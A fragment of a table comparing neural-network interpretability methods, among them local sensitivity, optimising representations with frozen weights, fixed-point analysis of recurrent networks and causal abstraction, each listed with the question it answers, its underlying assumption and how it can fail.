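| Local sensitivity G(r) | Which small changes in r matter? | The reader changes smoothly around r | It misses abrupt switches and the effects of large steps |
| Optimise r with frozen weights | Which vectors would perform this task? | The search can reach them from the chosen starting points | It finds vectors that the encoder never produces, or misses some that it does |
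| Fixed points and motifs | How does a recurrent network carry out the task? | Inputs stay constant within each phase | It misses cycles, and one interrupted path suggests that nothing is shared |
| Causal abstraction | Does the network follow this algorithm? | The permitted maps suit the network's own code | A flexible map supplies the algorithm, or a linear map joins unrelated directions |
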